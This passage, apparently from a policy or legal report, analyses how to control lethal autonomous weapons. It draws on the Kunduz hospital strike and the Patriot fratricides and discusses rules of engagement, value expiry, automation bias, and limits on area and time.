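Crewed forces also attack when their information is missing or outdated. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counts 30 dead. Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives MSF's figure of 42.

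The US military had the information that should have prevented the attack. MSF had told several commands where the hospital was, and Defense Department databases had listed it as a hospital for a year. But the gunship took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, to help troops in an emergency. According to the public radio station KIOS (2015), those troops turned out not to need it, so commanders diverted it to Kunduz, still without a briefing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* says the crew left with only a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. This was not unusual, because crews could receive the rest of the information electronically on the way.

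Then the gunship's satellite data link failed. A ground commander had emailed the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but the crew never received it, according to The Washington Times (2016).

The crew could still talk by radio to troops on the ground, who wanted it to attack a compound they believed the Taliban held. The coordinates led to an empty field. The crew saw a large compound about 300 metres away and asked whether this was the target. The troops could not see either compound, but confirmed that it was after asking their Afghan partners. When the crew later checked the coordinates from a better position and saw a different compound, it asked for a description. It was told of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly matched the hospital. According to Drake, senior officials also confirmed the hospital's coordinates without checking their own no-strike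 list.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08. From 2:19, MSF staff and a UN office warned several commands, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise that the gunship was attacking the hospital. By then it had fired 211 rounds over half an hour.

The crew noticed that something was wrong and asked questions, but an autonomous weapon without the no-strike list might have attacked any building that matched its target profile. If the hospital's coordinates had been in memory, software could have blocked the attack no matter who had confirmed the target. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) reports that the US military decided after the strike to load no-strike coordinates before takeoff. This safeguard needs no communications link during the mission, but it suits hospitals better than tanks because a hospital's protection usually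 lasts much longer than a tank's military value.

### Jamming and small messages

The gunship lost its link because equipment failed, but in Ukraine both armies jam the radio signals that carry drone video and commands. Both have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, although the cable limits the drones' range and can snag or break. Some other drones can lock on to a target and finish the attack after losing contact with their operator. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that enemies will use electronic warfare to turn an armed force's reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

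Links can also fail without enemy action. On 24 July 2025, a software failure shut down Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was down along the entire front. In the invented model, a gap that long has a 39% chance of including at least one relevant change. Conroy points out that autonomous weapons usually depend on data and communications from private companies such as SpaceX, so commanders may have little control over when service returns.

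Autonomous weapons are most attractive where communication links are unreliable, because they can keep fighting without an operator, but updates may not arrive there, leaving the adjustable values out of date. If a link is good enough for constant updates, it may also be good enough for a person to approve each strike. A commander may then have a legal duty to use it that way, which would make adjustable values unnecessary.

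The main reply is that many links are between these extremes. Suppose a jammed link carries only 100 bits per second. An update with a target type, a rating, an expiry time and a signature might be 400 bits, which would take four seconds to send. One second of video at a million bits per second would take nearly three hours. If each copy of the update had only a 20% chance of arriving and the losses were independent, sending it 20 times would take 80 seconds and give about a 99% chance that at least one copy got through. Repetition does not help against a jammer that blocks every copy.

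Some weapons already receive small updates in flight. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot air-defence battery can send updated sensor readings by radio to a missile it has fired, which changes the missile's course. Such updates are therefore technically possible, but this example does not show that they would get through heavy jamming.

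The reply has a weakness, because approving a strike can also take little data. A weapon could send a short text reporting a tank beside a house and 0.4 expected deaths, and a person could answer yes or no. Video takes far more data, but it lets the person check whether the report is true. At Kunduz, the troops approved the target over a voice radio without seeing it, and their approval added confidence without protecting anyone.

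A yes or no can still be useful if the operator has information that the weapon lacks. In the valley, the weapon has the tank and the house in view, but the operator knows that the assault is off. Even without video, the operator could refuse the strike because the tank is no longer worth the risk. For a single weapon with a narrow but steady link, asking the operator about each strike may be better than updating the ceiling. Updates are more useful when the link works only now and then, or when one staff controls too many weapons to decide on each strike, since one broadcast can lower the ceiling for 200 weapons at once.

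Requiring approval for every strike also has a military disadvantage. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force banned the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A weapon looking for a stationary tank can usually wait much longer for approval.

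### Operators under pressure

Even with a perfect link, a staff may have too many values to keep current. Suppose it rates 12 types of target in each of five sectors, and each rating needs to change every five hours on average. The staff would have to make 12 changes an hour, or one every five minutes, day and night.

Software can reduce this load by collecting reports and suggesting new ratings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven and only 20 people, performed comparably to a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But when software does most of the work, the remaining people may start to accept its suggestions without checking them, which researchers call automation bias.

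The Patriot shootdowns show how this can happen. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 it mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would check the target again before the system could fire. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile hit a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

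Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, says that the officer either did not know the system was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An operator could make a similar mistake with a harm ceiling, for example by raising the rating of tanks to prepare for an expected attack without realising that a weapon was already circling above one. Before the change takes effect, the control screen could show which strikes it would immediately permit.

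The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. During the invasion, Patriot engaged nine real missiles and mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate per flight was tiny, but two of the system's 11 engagements were mistakes. Software that suggests ratings could likewise be very accurate overall and still be wrong in a large share of the rare cases where it recommends something drastic. The board also found that batteries sometimes had weak communication links even to their own battalion headquarters, so crews could not easily check the system's output.

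More attentive operators might have caught these errors, but people find it very hard to watch a reliable machine for long periods. An American general described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervision in these conditions, and warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

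Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice.

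These differences are modest, and switching was sometimes the right choice. The participants were also civilians, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. As a share of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

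Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they also took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI, so the experiment cannot prove that training was the cause. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while the civilians hardly responded to this information.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. People can ignore correct information from machines in combat too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

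An operator who trusts the software too much may approve a higher rating because of a decoy column, while one who trusts it too little may keep the old rating after the software has correctly detected a retreat. Either error could leave a weapon with the wrong value. ARI argues that time pressure and automation bias turn human supervision into rubber-stamping. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but they took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so their results provide little evidence of how operators would perform late in a night shift.

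Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs make people check a system's output independently. Officers could do this by entering their own rating before they see the software's suggestion. This would take longer, and a staff with 12 changes an hour could probably do it only for increases, where a mistake would put civilians at risk.

### What to do when updates stop

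Some updates will fail to arrive, so the designers must decide what the weapon does without them. The simplest option is to keep using the last value, but in the valley this would allow the strike at the roadside house. A safer design gives every value an expiry time, after which the weapon either reverts to the lowest ceiling or ends its mission.

| Rule when updates stop | At the roadside house at 2 a.m. | Main drawback |
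|---|---|---|
| Keep the last value | The weapon may attack | Civilians may die for very little military gain |
| Let the value expire, then use the lowest ceiling | The weapon does not attack | It misses valuable targets near civilians, and may still attack elsewhere after a ceasefire |
| Let the value expire, then end the mission | The weapon does not attack | An enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming alone |

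The table assumes that the value has expired by two o'clock. If the staff last confirmed the rating at 11:30 p.m., a two-hour expiry would prevent the strike, but a four-hour expiry would not. In the invented model, a value has just under a 10% chance of being outdated after half an hour and about a 50% chance after three and a half hours. To keep the risk below 10%, a staff would choose a half-hour expiry and would need to confirm its ratings at least that often. The weapon would also need a clock that an enemy could not alter with false satellite navigation signals.

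Expiry matters most for high ratings, because these can endanger civilians. A force could therefore make every increase temporary but keep every reduction in place until someone replaced it. A tank rated at 3 might drop to 1 after half an hour without contact and to 0 after an hour.

Reverting to the lowest ceiling lets the weapon go on attacking tanks in empty country, where most of its attacks may take place. In the valley, a rating of 0 would rule out even the strike in the orchard. But the lowest ceiling protects civilians only if the weapon can detect them. It also does not help if the tank should no longer be attacked at all, for example because the attacker's own troops have captured it or the two sides have agreed to stop fighting.

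Ending the mission also works in these cases if the weapon can do so safely. Some loitering munitions can fly home and land, but others must crash or destroy themselves, and one that fails to explode can kill a civilian later. Before launch, the commander therefore has to choose a safe place for the weapon to crash or self-destruct, and the weapon needs enough fuel to get there.

Schmitt and Thurnher quote a 2012 Pentagon directive that required an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time its commander intended or, if it could not, to stop or request human input before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link cannot request input, so if it cannot finish in time, it has to stop.

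The best rule may combine both fallbacks by keeping the weapon at the lowest ceiling for a short period, in case the link returns, and then ending the mission. Its main weakness is that commanders can relax it. If jamming ends half of a unit's missions early, the unit's commander will be tempted to let the values last longer. In the invented model, a value that expires after half an hour has a just under 10% chance of being outdated by then. Extending the expiry to an hour would raise that chance to 18%.

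## What can rules of engagement add?

A value that expires after half an hour protects civilians only if a commander who is losing missions to jamming cannot extend that limit to a day. Someone more senior has to set and control the limit. Armed forces already divide authority this way through rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where, against whom and on whose authority force may be used. For an autonomous weapon, these orders can specify who may change its values. They can also cover events that a harm ceiling does not, such as a ceasefire or a surrender.

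### Who issues the rules

According to legend, an American commander at Bunker Hill in 1775 told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of their enemies' eyes. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter, describes the order as an early example because it specified when infantry could use deadly force.

Modern rules are much longer. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists sample rules on subjects from self-defence to sea mines, with blanks for details such as distances and types of weapon. The rules permit or limit force, but do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. Some countries treat them as binding orders and others as guidance. A programmer has to choose one, because a weapon either applies a condition or does not.

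Governments approve rules of engagement, and bodies such as the UN approve them for the operations they run. In the United States, the defense secretary approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions, which must comply with the law and with their superiors' rules. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army guide, lists three purposes for the rules: to pass guidance from the president and the defense secretary down to the troops, to control the change from peace to war, and to help with planning. The guidance matters most when a commander cannot reach anyone more senior, and a weapon that has lost its communications link is similarly cut off.

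Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war but never looser, because no government can authorise by order what the law forbids. An attack that the rules permit must still pass the legal test. A government may have political reasons to allow less than the law does, such as keeping an ally's support or winning over the local population. In examples given by Cole and colleagues, a commander may forbid any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians, forbid any that would probably kill children or more than a set number of people, or order that a target be disabled instead of destroyed.

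Each commander may tighten the rules from above but not relax them. Suppose a government lets military advantage values last for up to an hour without confirmation, and a division commander reduces this to half an hour. A brigade commander may then choose ten minutes but not forty. Higher commanders can also "retain" a rule, which means that nobody below them may use it without their approval. They can approve its use for one attack, or for a particular period, area or mission. A brigade commander who wants values to last longer would have to request the change, and the request would leave a record. The drawback is that the battle may have changed before the answer arrives.

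The Sanremo handbook also adopts a cautious default, under which commanders may do only what the rules authorise, except in self-defence. This default would suit software well. If the rules permit attacks on tanks and the weapon detects an unlisted rocket launcher, it should not attack, even if the launcher is a lawful and more valuable target.

Allies may have different rules of engagement. Cole and colleagues would rather allies negotiate than settle for whatever the most restrictive member accepts, and they suggest a table showing each country's rules. If several countries share a network of weapons, the software needs such a table too. Without it, one ally's operator could order a strike forbidden by the country that launched the weapon.

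States generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations, so outsiders can seldom check what a force has decided. The public texts are mostly guides for drafting and training, such as the Sanremo handbook and the US Naval War College's *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

### What a target is and what it does

Status-based rules of engagement allow an attack because of what the target is. Once a government has declared an enemy army a hostile force, soldiers may attack its tanks even when the tanks are refuelling or parked. Conduct-based rules allow force only against someone who commits a hostile act, such as opening fire, or shows hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent attack.

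A status-based rule suits a weapon with a target profile, because a tank's shape and heat are much the same whatever its crew is planning. The weapon must still comply with proportionality and spare a crew that surrenders, but it does not have to infer anyone's intent.

Sensors can detect some hostile acts, such as a muzzle flash or a shell in flight. Hostile intent is much harder to detect. Cole and colleagues define it as a combination of capability and intention, and require a reasonable belief, based on everything known at the time, that an attack is imminent. They list possible signs, including aiming a weapon, coming within firing range, pointing a targeting radar and ignoring a warning. A machine could measure several of these, but they state in the handbook that there is "no checklist" that will conclusively establish hostile intent.

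Suppose a pickup truck speeds towards a checkpoint and does not slow down when soldiers shout. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or may be taking a wounded child to hospital. The truck's speed, its distance and the driver's failure to respond are the same in both cases. Soldiers can gather more evidence by changing position, signalling or firing a warning shot. A machine could do some of this, but it would have to interpret the driver's reaction. People also get these judgments wrong, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner. But the crew had to judge the intent of one aircraft, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance which combinations of signs will count as hostile intent for every vehicle the weapon may meet.

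An uncrewed weapon has the advantage of having no life of its own to protect. Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, suggests ordering such weapons to hold fire until someone shoots at them. This would help to reveal who is a combatant, and the weapon would not have to infer intent. The approach is good for a weapon operating alone, although a farmer may shoot at a drone over the farmyard without being a fighter. A weapon that is guarding troops cannot always wait, because the first shot may kill one of them.

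### Thurnher's control measures

Thurnher wrote the article for commanders shortly before proposing the sliding scale. It argues that autonomous weapons would be lawful in most circumstances but recommends further controls because the legal questions are unsettled and some uses are unnecessarily risky.

Commanders should make sure the weapon's software contains the current rules of engagement and any tactical directives and national caveats, which are restrictions a country places on its own forces. They should also make sure the weapon receives revisions quickly. If it can't be updated in the field, they must be able to recall and reprogram it. Thurnher expects this to be hardest for underwater weapons that rarely communicate with headquarters.

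A weapon that cannot receive new rules may not receive a recall order either. The practical solution is to set contact times before launch. If an underwater weapon surfaces every 12 hours and a ceasefire begins an hour after its last contact, it will operate under wartime rules for the first 11 hours of the ceasefire. Whoever approves the mission must accept that delay or shorten the interval.

Thurnher also favours using these weapons in places with few civilians and against targets of particularly high value, and recommends keeping them mainly for high-intensity conflicts with status-based rules. They are less suitable for counterinsurgency, where fighters and civilians are hard to tell apart. Commanders may also want to keep them out of emergencies if the target is not on a preset list. This is sound advice, but emergencies are when a force will most want to use whatever is available.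 The gunship that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had taken off early to help troops in an emergency, and it attacked even though its crew could ask questions.

Every weapon should have a human override, so that a commander can shut it down or recall it immediately. An order to stop is short enough to send over a poor link, but it has to arrive in time. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, notes that once an existing defensive gun has fired, the people overseeing it can only prevent further shots. An override for a loitering munition may similarly stop working at some point in its final dive, and the commander needs to know when that point is.

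Finally, Thurnher wants triggers that make the weapon seek human guidance before it attacks. The main example is expected civilian harm above a preset limit, which a harm ceiling also requires the weapon to refer to a human. Commanders would need procedures and staff to answer quickly, and those answering would need a very clear picture of the weapon's situation. Thurnher warns that this oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

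Operators can end up approving strikes without proper review because of automation bias, but also because badly set triggers send them too many requests. Suppose 200 weapons each refer one strike every two hours, and a proper answer takes five minutes. The staff receives 100 requests an hour, so more than eight officers must work without a break. If only four are on duty, each request gets 2.4 minutes. The force then has to add officers, fly fewer weapons or let the weapons call off more strikes without asking. Raising the harm ceiling would also reduce the number of requests, but by letting weapons carry out strikes that somebody had thought a person should review. A force could check whether its officers are still paying attention by mixing in simulated requests that they ought to refuse.

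Rules of engagement can also use triggers other than harm. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes rules that require a system to flag unexpected events and its operator to report them to a superior. The rules could also set regular time checks and state when a commander must consult a lawyer. Time checks are easy to program, but flagging unexpected events is harder because the weapon has to recognise that something is unusual. A column of ambulances might stand out, but tanks driving to a surrender ceremony would look like an ordinary target.

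### Turning a rule into conditions

An ordinary rule of engagement might read, "Until 0600, forces may attack positively identified enemy tanks in the valley, unless the crew is surrendering or the expected civilian harm is excessive. Attacks within 300 metres of the village require the brigade commander's approval."

A programmer might translate it like this:

| Words in the rule | Condition for the weapon | Result |
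|---|---|---|
| "Until 0600" | The strike would land before 06:00 | Sensor test |
| "in the valley" | The target is inside a stored boundary | Sensor test |
| "tanks" | Shape and heat match the target profile | Sensor test, with a threshold that a person chooses |
| "positively identified" | Two different sensors agree | Sensor test that only approximates the words |
| "enemy" | The tank sends no friendly signal; refer if friendly troops may be nearby | Sensor test, then referral |
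| "within 300 metres of the village" | The target is less than 300 metres from a stored boundary | Referral |
| "surrendering" | Refer if people are outside the tank or a white flag is visible | Mostly resists translation |
| "excessive" | Refer if expected harm is above the ceiling | Resists translation; a human's number replaces it |

Even the simple conditions need care. If the weapon checks its clock at 05:59:30 and takes 40 seconds to dive, it will hit the tank after the permission has ended. The village boundary has to come from a map, and families who have fled the village may be camping 400 metres outside it.

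How often a "positively identified" tank is really a tank depends on both the sensor's accuracy and the number of other vehicles nearby. Suppose the valley contains 10 tanks and 990 tractors, lorries and cars. A sensor recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes only 1% of the other vehicles for tanks. It will report about 9.5 real tanks and 9.9 false ones, so just over half of the "tanks" it reports are something else. If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, only about 1% of the vehicles that both sensors identify as tanks will be false. But the errors may not be independent, because an excavator with a long arm and a hot engine could register as a tank on both a camera and a heat sensor.

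The term "enemy" is hard to apply when both armies use the same model of tank, or when one has captured tanks from the other. A tank that sends no friendly signal may be a friendly tank with a broken transmitter, so under the translated rule, doubtful cases go to a person who knows where friendly units are.

Surrender is a harder case. A crew that climbs out of its vehicle may be giving up, repairing a track or preparing to fight on foot, and a heat sensor may detect the people but not a white flag. Requiring the weapon to refer the decision to a human operator whenever it detects people outside the vehicle protects a crew that is surrendering. But an enemy who learns of this condition can keep a soldier sitting on every turret, and the weapon would then never attack while its link to the operator is down. If the programmer drops the condition, the weapon may kill people who have surrendered,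 which the law forbids.

The translation also shows where the military advantage value belongs. Cole and colleagues end their discussion of targeting with an 11-step checklist. Software could handle some steps by consulting stored data, such as whether the target is on a no-strike list. Another step asks whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage "in current circumstances". Software can't determine that from a list written last week, but it can get at least a rough answer from a value that people keep current. The checklist ends with an instruction to keep monitoring even after permission to attack, and to reassess if circumstances change.

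### Why rules are hard for machines

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, describes the difficulties of such a translation more generally and identifies three.

Some rules, such as a deadline of 06:00, are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them. Others, such as a duty to treat people with respect, are abstract and cover countless situations that nobody has listed. Computer commands are concrete, moral rules are often abstract, and the laws of war include both kinds.

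The words are also imprecise. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman observes that this rule can be very restrictive or very permissive, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. In the Sanremo handbook, Cole and colleagues warn readers not to confuse two meanings of proportionality. In self-defence, "proportional" force means no more than is needed to stop the threat, while proportionality in attack concerns harm to civilians. A programmer who used the self-defence test for both could produce a weapon that limits its force against a gunman but ignores the risk to civilians nearby.

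The third difficulty is that rules have to be applied together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. According to Schieman, rules of engagement in counterinsurgencies have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving life-saving care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A machine that checked only for the emblem would detect no conflict between the two rules, but a soldier may notice that an unmarked vehicle is carrying wounded people, whom the protection is meant to help.

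Schieman considers a strong objection that a weapon does not need to understand the rules if its behaviour complies with them, and that a system trained on many lawful attacks might behave better than soldiers do. Schieman partly sympathises but replies that such a system would learn only an approximation of the law. It might learn not to target civilians in circumstances like those in its training, when the rule is never to target them. Nobody could inspect the system to be sure which rule it had learned.

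Schieman also doubted that learned systems could cope with unfamiliar cases. There is less reason for that doubt now, because AI models have become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions in new situations. Knowing what a model has learned is still a serious problem, though not for an explicit condition such as the 300-metre limit, which anyone can read in the code. But the conditions depend on object-recognition software, which is usually learned. For example, a programmer can write an absolute ban on attacking civilians, but the weapon will apply it only to people it recognises as civilians.

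### New rules or existing ones?

Boddens Hosang argued in 2021 that the traditional system of rules of engagement can cope with autonomous weapons, but may eventually need to move from rules for operators to rules for particular weapons. Armed forces already do something similar when they issue tactical directives for certain weapons, such as a ban on firing artillery unless someone can see the target. Rules of engagement normally leave out proportionality because soldiers learn in training that it applies to every rule, but someone has to write it down for an autonomous weapon.

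Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, contends that appropriate rules and measures already exist, and cites a Pentagon directive that requires the people who use these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement. That duty is important, but it does not give the weapon itself a condition to check when it finds, for example, a tank beside a house at night.

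In the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), Camilla Cooper, a Norwegian scholar of military law, proposes that autonomous weapons have the 
same controls built in that armed forces already use for soldiers. These are target lists, rules of engagement, estimates of civilian harm and limits on who may approve a strike. For example, a weapon could be permitted to attack bridges only where and when the enemy is likely to cross them. It could be permitted to attack people only if they were unambiguously attacking one's own forces, although Cooper treats the ethics of this as a separate question. If unidentified people entered the blast area, the weapon would cancel the attack.

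This would protect civilians as long as the weapon detects them, but one farm worker in view would stop it from attacking the tank, even in the valley's orchard, where the expected harm was only 0.05 deaths. A force that finds this too restrictive will want to let the weapon accept some harm, and will then need a harm ceiling and someone to keep it up to date.

Marcin Marcinko, a Polish legal scholar, leaves the question open in the proceedings of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023). Marcinko notes that rules of engagement are written for situations and often leave soldiers to rely on their knowledge, experience and intuition to decide how to react.

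The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the same general rule can govern soldiers and weapons if it is translated separately for each weapon's sensors. A munition with a camera can look for people near a tank. The Harpy detects radar emissions, so it cannot apply a condition about people near the radar, and its commander has to make sure in some other way that no civilians are there. Separate translations add work, since a force with ten types of weapon in five sectors may have to revise 50 of them when one rule changes, and test each again after a software update. Vestner suggests that the rules could also specify when an algorithm that develops new features needs another legal review.

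Translating the rules well will not help if governments relax them. The ICRC warned in March 2026 that states were loosening the constraints on where, and against what, they may use autonomous weapons, and that this could erode existing limits. Rules of engagement are easy to relax because the authority that issued a strict rule can replace it with a weaker one, usually in secret.

### Autonomous weapons in the targeting process

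Cherry and Johnson, American officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, also think existing law and procedures are sufficient. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes how an autonomous weapon would pass through the six phases of the US targeting process.

In the first phase, the commander sets the aims of the operation. The rules of engagement apply from this point, and can limit the weapon's targets, range, time in the air and munitions. In the second phase, staff identify possible targets and check that each is lawful. In the third, they compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm from each. In the fourth, the commander makes the proportionality judgment and decides whether to approve the attack. Units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase, and the results are assessed in the sixth. The phases can overlap,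 and the cycle continues until the operation ends.

The process gives people several chances to reject an autonomous weapon before launch. The comparison in the third phase is especially useful, because staff who have to compare weapons in writing are less likely to overlook a human-controlled weapon that would do less harm.

The approval process works best when the commander knows the target. If the target is a radar on a particular hill, the commander can base approval on a real estimate of who lives nearby, and the approval remains valid only while the attack is still proportionate. The commander has no such estimate when approving a munition that searches a valley for tanks.

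US doctrine has a faster procedure for targets that appear during an operation, in which a unit finds, fixes, tracks, targets, engages and assesses them. The "target" step repeats the earlier checks, including proportionality. Cherry and Johnson would let an autonomous weapon carry out any of these steps if it was designed, tested and certified to do so and complied with the law. But they think such weapons are unlikely to be able to assess proportionality in complex places such as cities soon, and they expect commanders or operators to keep that decision. They would therefore use the weapons in simple environments where civilian harm is a minimal concern, or where precautions can reduce it enough. A valley with farmhouses along the road may not meet this condition.

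## What do limits on area and time achieve?

Even if a weapon should not search the whole valley, it may be acceptable to let it search part of the valley for part of the night. The commander could confine it to the northern end, where nobody lives, and make it stop at one in the morning. Such limits need no radio link once the weapon is in the air, and they can protect people whom its sensors would miss.

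Limits on area and time can keep the weapon where there are no civilians, so that even a mistaken strike is unlikely to hurt any. They can also keep the commander's judgment valid until the strike, because less can change in two hours than in a day. If the munition had to stop at one o'clock, it would not strike the tank beside the roadside house at two, even if nobody on the staff had noticed that the assault was off.

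A boundary also determines how much of the target selection people do themselves. Sari describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. A commander who draws the boundary around a single tank has almost chosen the target, while one who draws it around a whole valley leaves most of the narrowing to software.

### Sea, air, desert and city

An armed force can keep civilians out of an area most easily at sea and in the air, where it can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay away. On land it can put up barriers and warning signs, or broadcast warnings. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, notes that armed forces already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences.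 It warns that civilians are hard to exclude reliably from populated areas. It also says that controlling the surroundings does not remove the duty to judge proportionality, so possible harm to a fishing crew that never heard the warning must still be weighed.

How long an empty area stays empty depends partly on how fast civilians can reach it. Suppose a staff has checked that there are none in the area or within 20 kilometres of it. The earliest that one could arrive is:

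| Invented example | Speed | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 900 km/h | 80 seconds |
| Cargo ship | 37 km/h | 32 minutes |
| Car | 60 km/h | 20 minutes |
| Person on foot | 5 km/h | 4 hours |

An empty sky can fill within two minutes, so a one-hour time limit does little to ensure that it stays empty. Air-defence crews have to keep watching by radar and checking flight routes and identification signals. Ships are slower and easier to see on open water, although small boats can escape notice. In a desert, people gather at wells and along the roads that military vehicles use, even where the map may look empty.

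A city has no empty area, so a short time limit does little to protect people who are at home when the weapon arrives, though it still helps to keep a target's value up to date.

### How exposure grows

An invented example shows how quickly the danger to civilians grows as limits on area and time widen. A mission's exposure is its area in square kilometres multiplied by its length in hours. The example assumes that for every 50 units of exposure, one group of civilians comes close enough to a possible target to be hurt by a strike.

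| Invented example | Area | Time | Exposure | Expected civilian groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mission | 10 km² | 2 hours | 20 units | 0.4 |
| Large mission | 100 km² | 24 hours | 2,400 units | 48 |

The large mission covers ten times the area for twelve times as long, so it has 120 times the exposure. If groups arrive independently, the small mission has a 33% chance of encountering at least one, and the large mission is practically certain to encounter one. To keep the chance of an encounter below 10%, a commander could allow only about 5 units of exposure, such as 10 square kilometres for half an hour. These figures measure opportunities for harm, not deaths, because a group comes to harm only if the weapon strikes while the group is there.

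Area and time affect the commander's judgment differently, although the calculation treats them as interchangeable. Searching 10 square kilometres for 24 hours gives 240 units, and so does searching 100 square kilometres for 2.4 hours. In the earlier model of values that go out of date, a relevant change in the battle comes every five hours on average. The chance of at least one change before the mission ends is 99% for the 24-hour search and 38% for the shorter one. A commander who worries that targets will lose their value should therefore cut the time first. But a wide area may contain several separate fights, and a tank that matters in one may be worthless in another.

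Civilians are also unevenly distributed. In the small mission, 90% of the civilian groups might pass through a single square kilometre around a road junction. Excluding that square kilometre would reduce the area by a tenth and the expected number of groups from 0.4 to 0.04. But if the tanks also use the junction, excluding it removes most of the targets, and including it means most strikes happen where civilians are concentrated.

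People also often move together. If families flee in convoys of 20 groups, the small mission still encounters 0.4 groups on average, but it has only a 2% chance of encountering any, and if it does, it encounters 20 at once. A commander who looked only at the chance of an encounter would greatly underestimate the danger. Fighting drives people onto the roads, so an arrival rate measured on a quiet day will probably be too low once the weapon starts striking.

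The calculation leaves out people who are already in the area at launch. If a tank is parked beside an occupied farmhouse, the weapon may find it in the first ten minutes, so shortening the mission from four hours to two won't protect the family. Moving the boundary to exclude the tank and the farmhouse would protect them.

### Controlling the weapon, its surroundings and its users

The 2020 study grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. It sorts controls into three kinds. Controls on the weapon limit its targets, area, time and effects, and include fail-safes that stop it if it goes outside these limits. Controls on the surroundings include exclusion zones and barriers. Controls through users let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

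No single combination of controls suited every scenario, so Boulanin and colleagues recommend strengthening one kind of control where another is weak. A ship's crew under missile attack has too little time to judge each target, so its weapon needs a narrow target profile and clear surroundings. If an enemy may jam the link to a weapon, the commander can't rely on supervision and needs tighter limits on the weapon itself. A weapon that stays active for longer needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area. During a flight, a weapon needs less supervision while travelling than while armed and searching.

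Supervision takes a lot of people. The study cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to operate uncrewed vehicles safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

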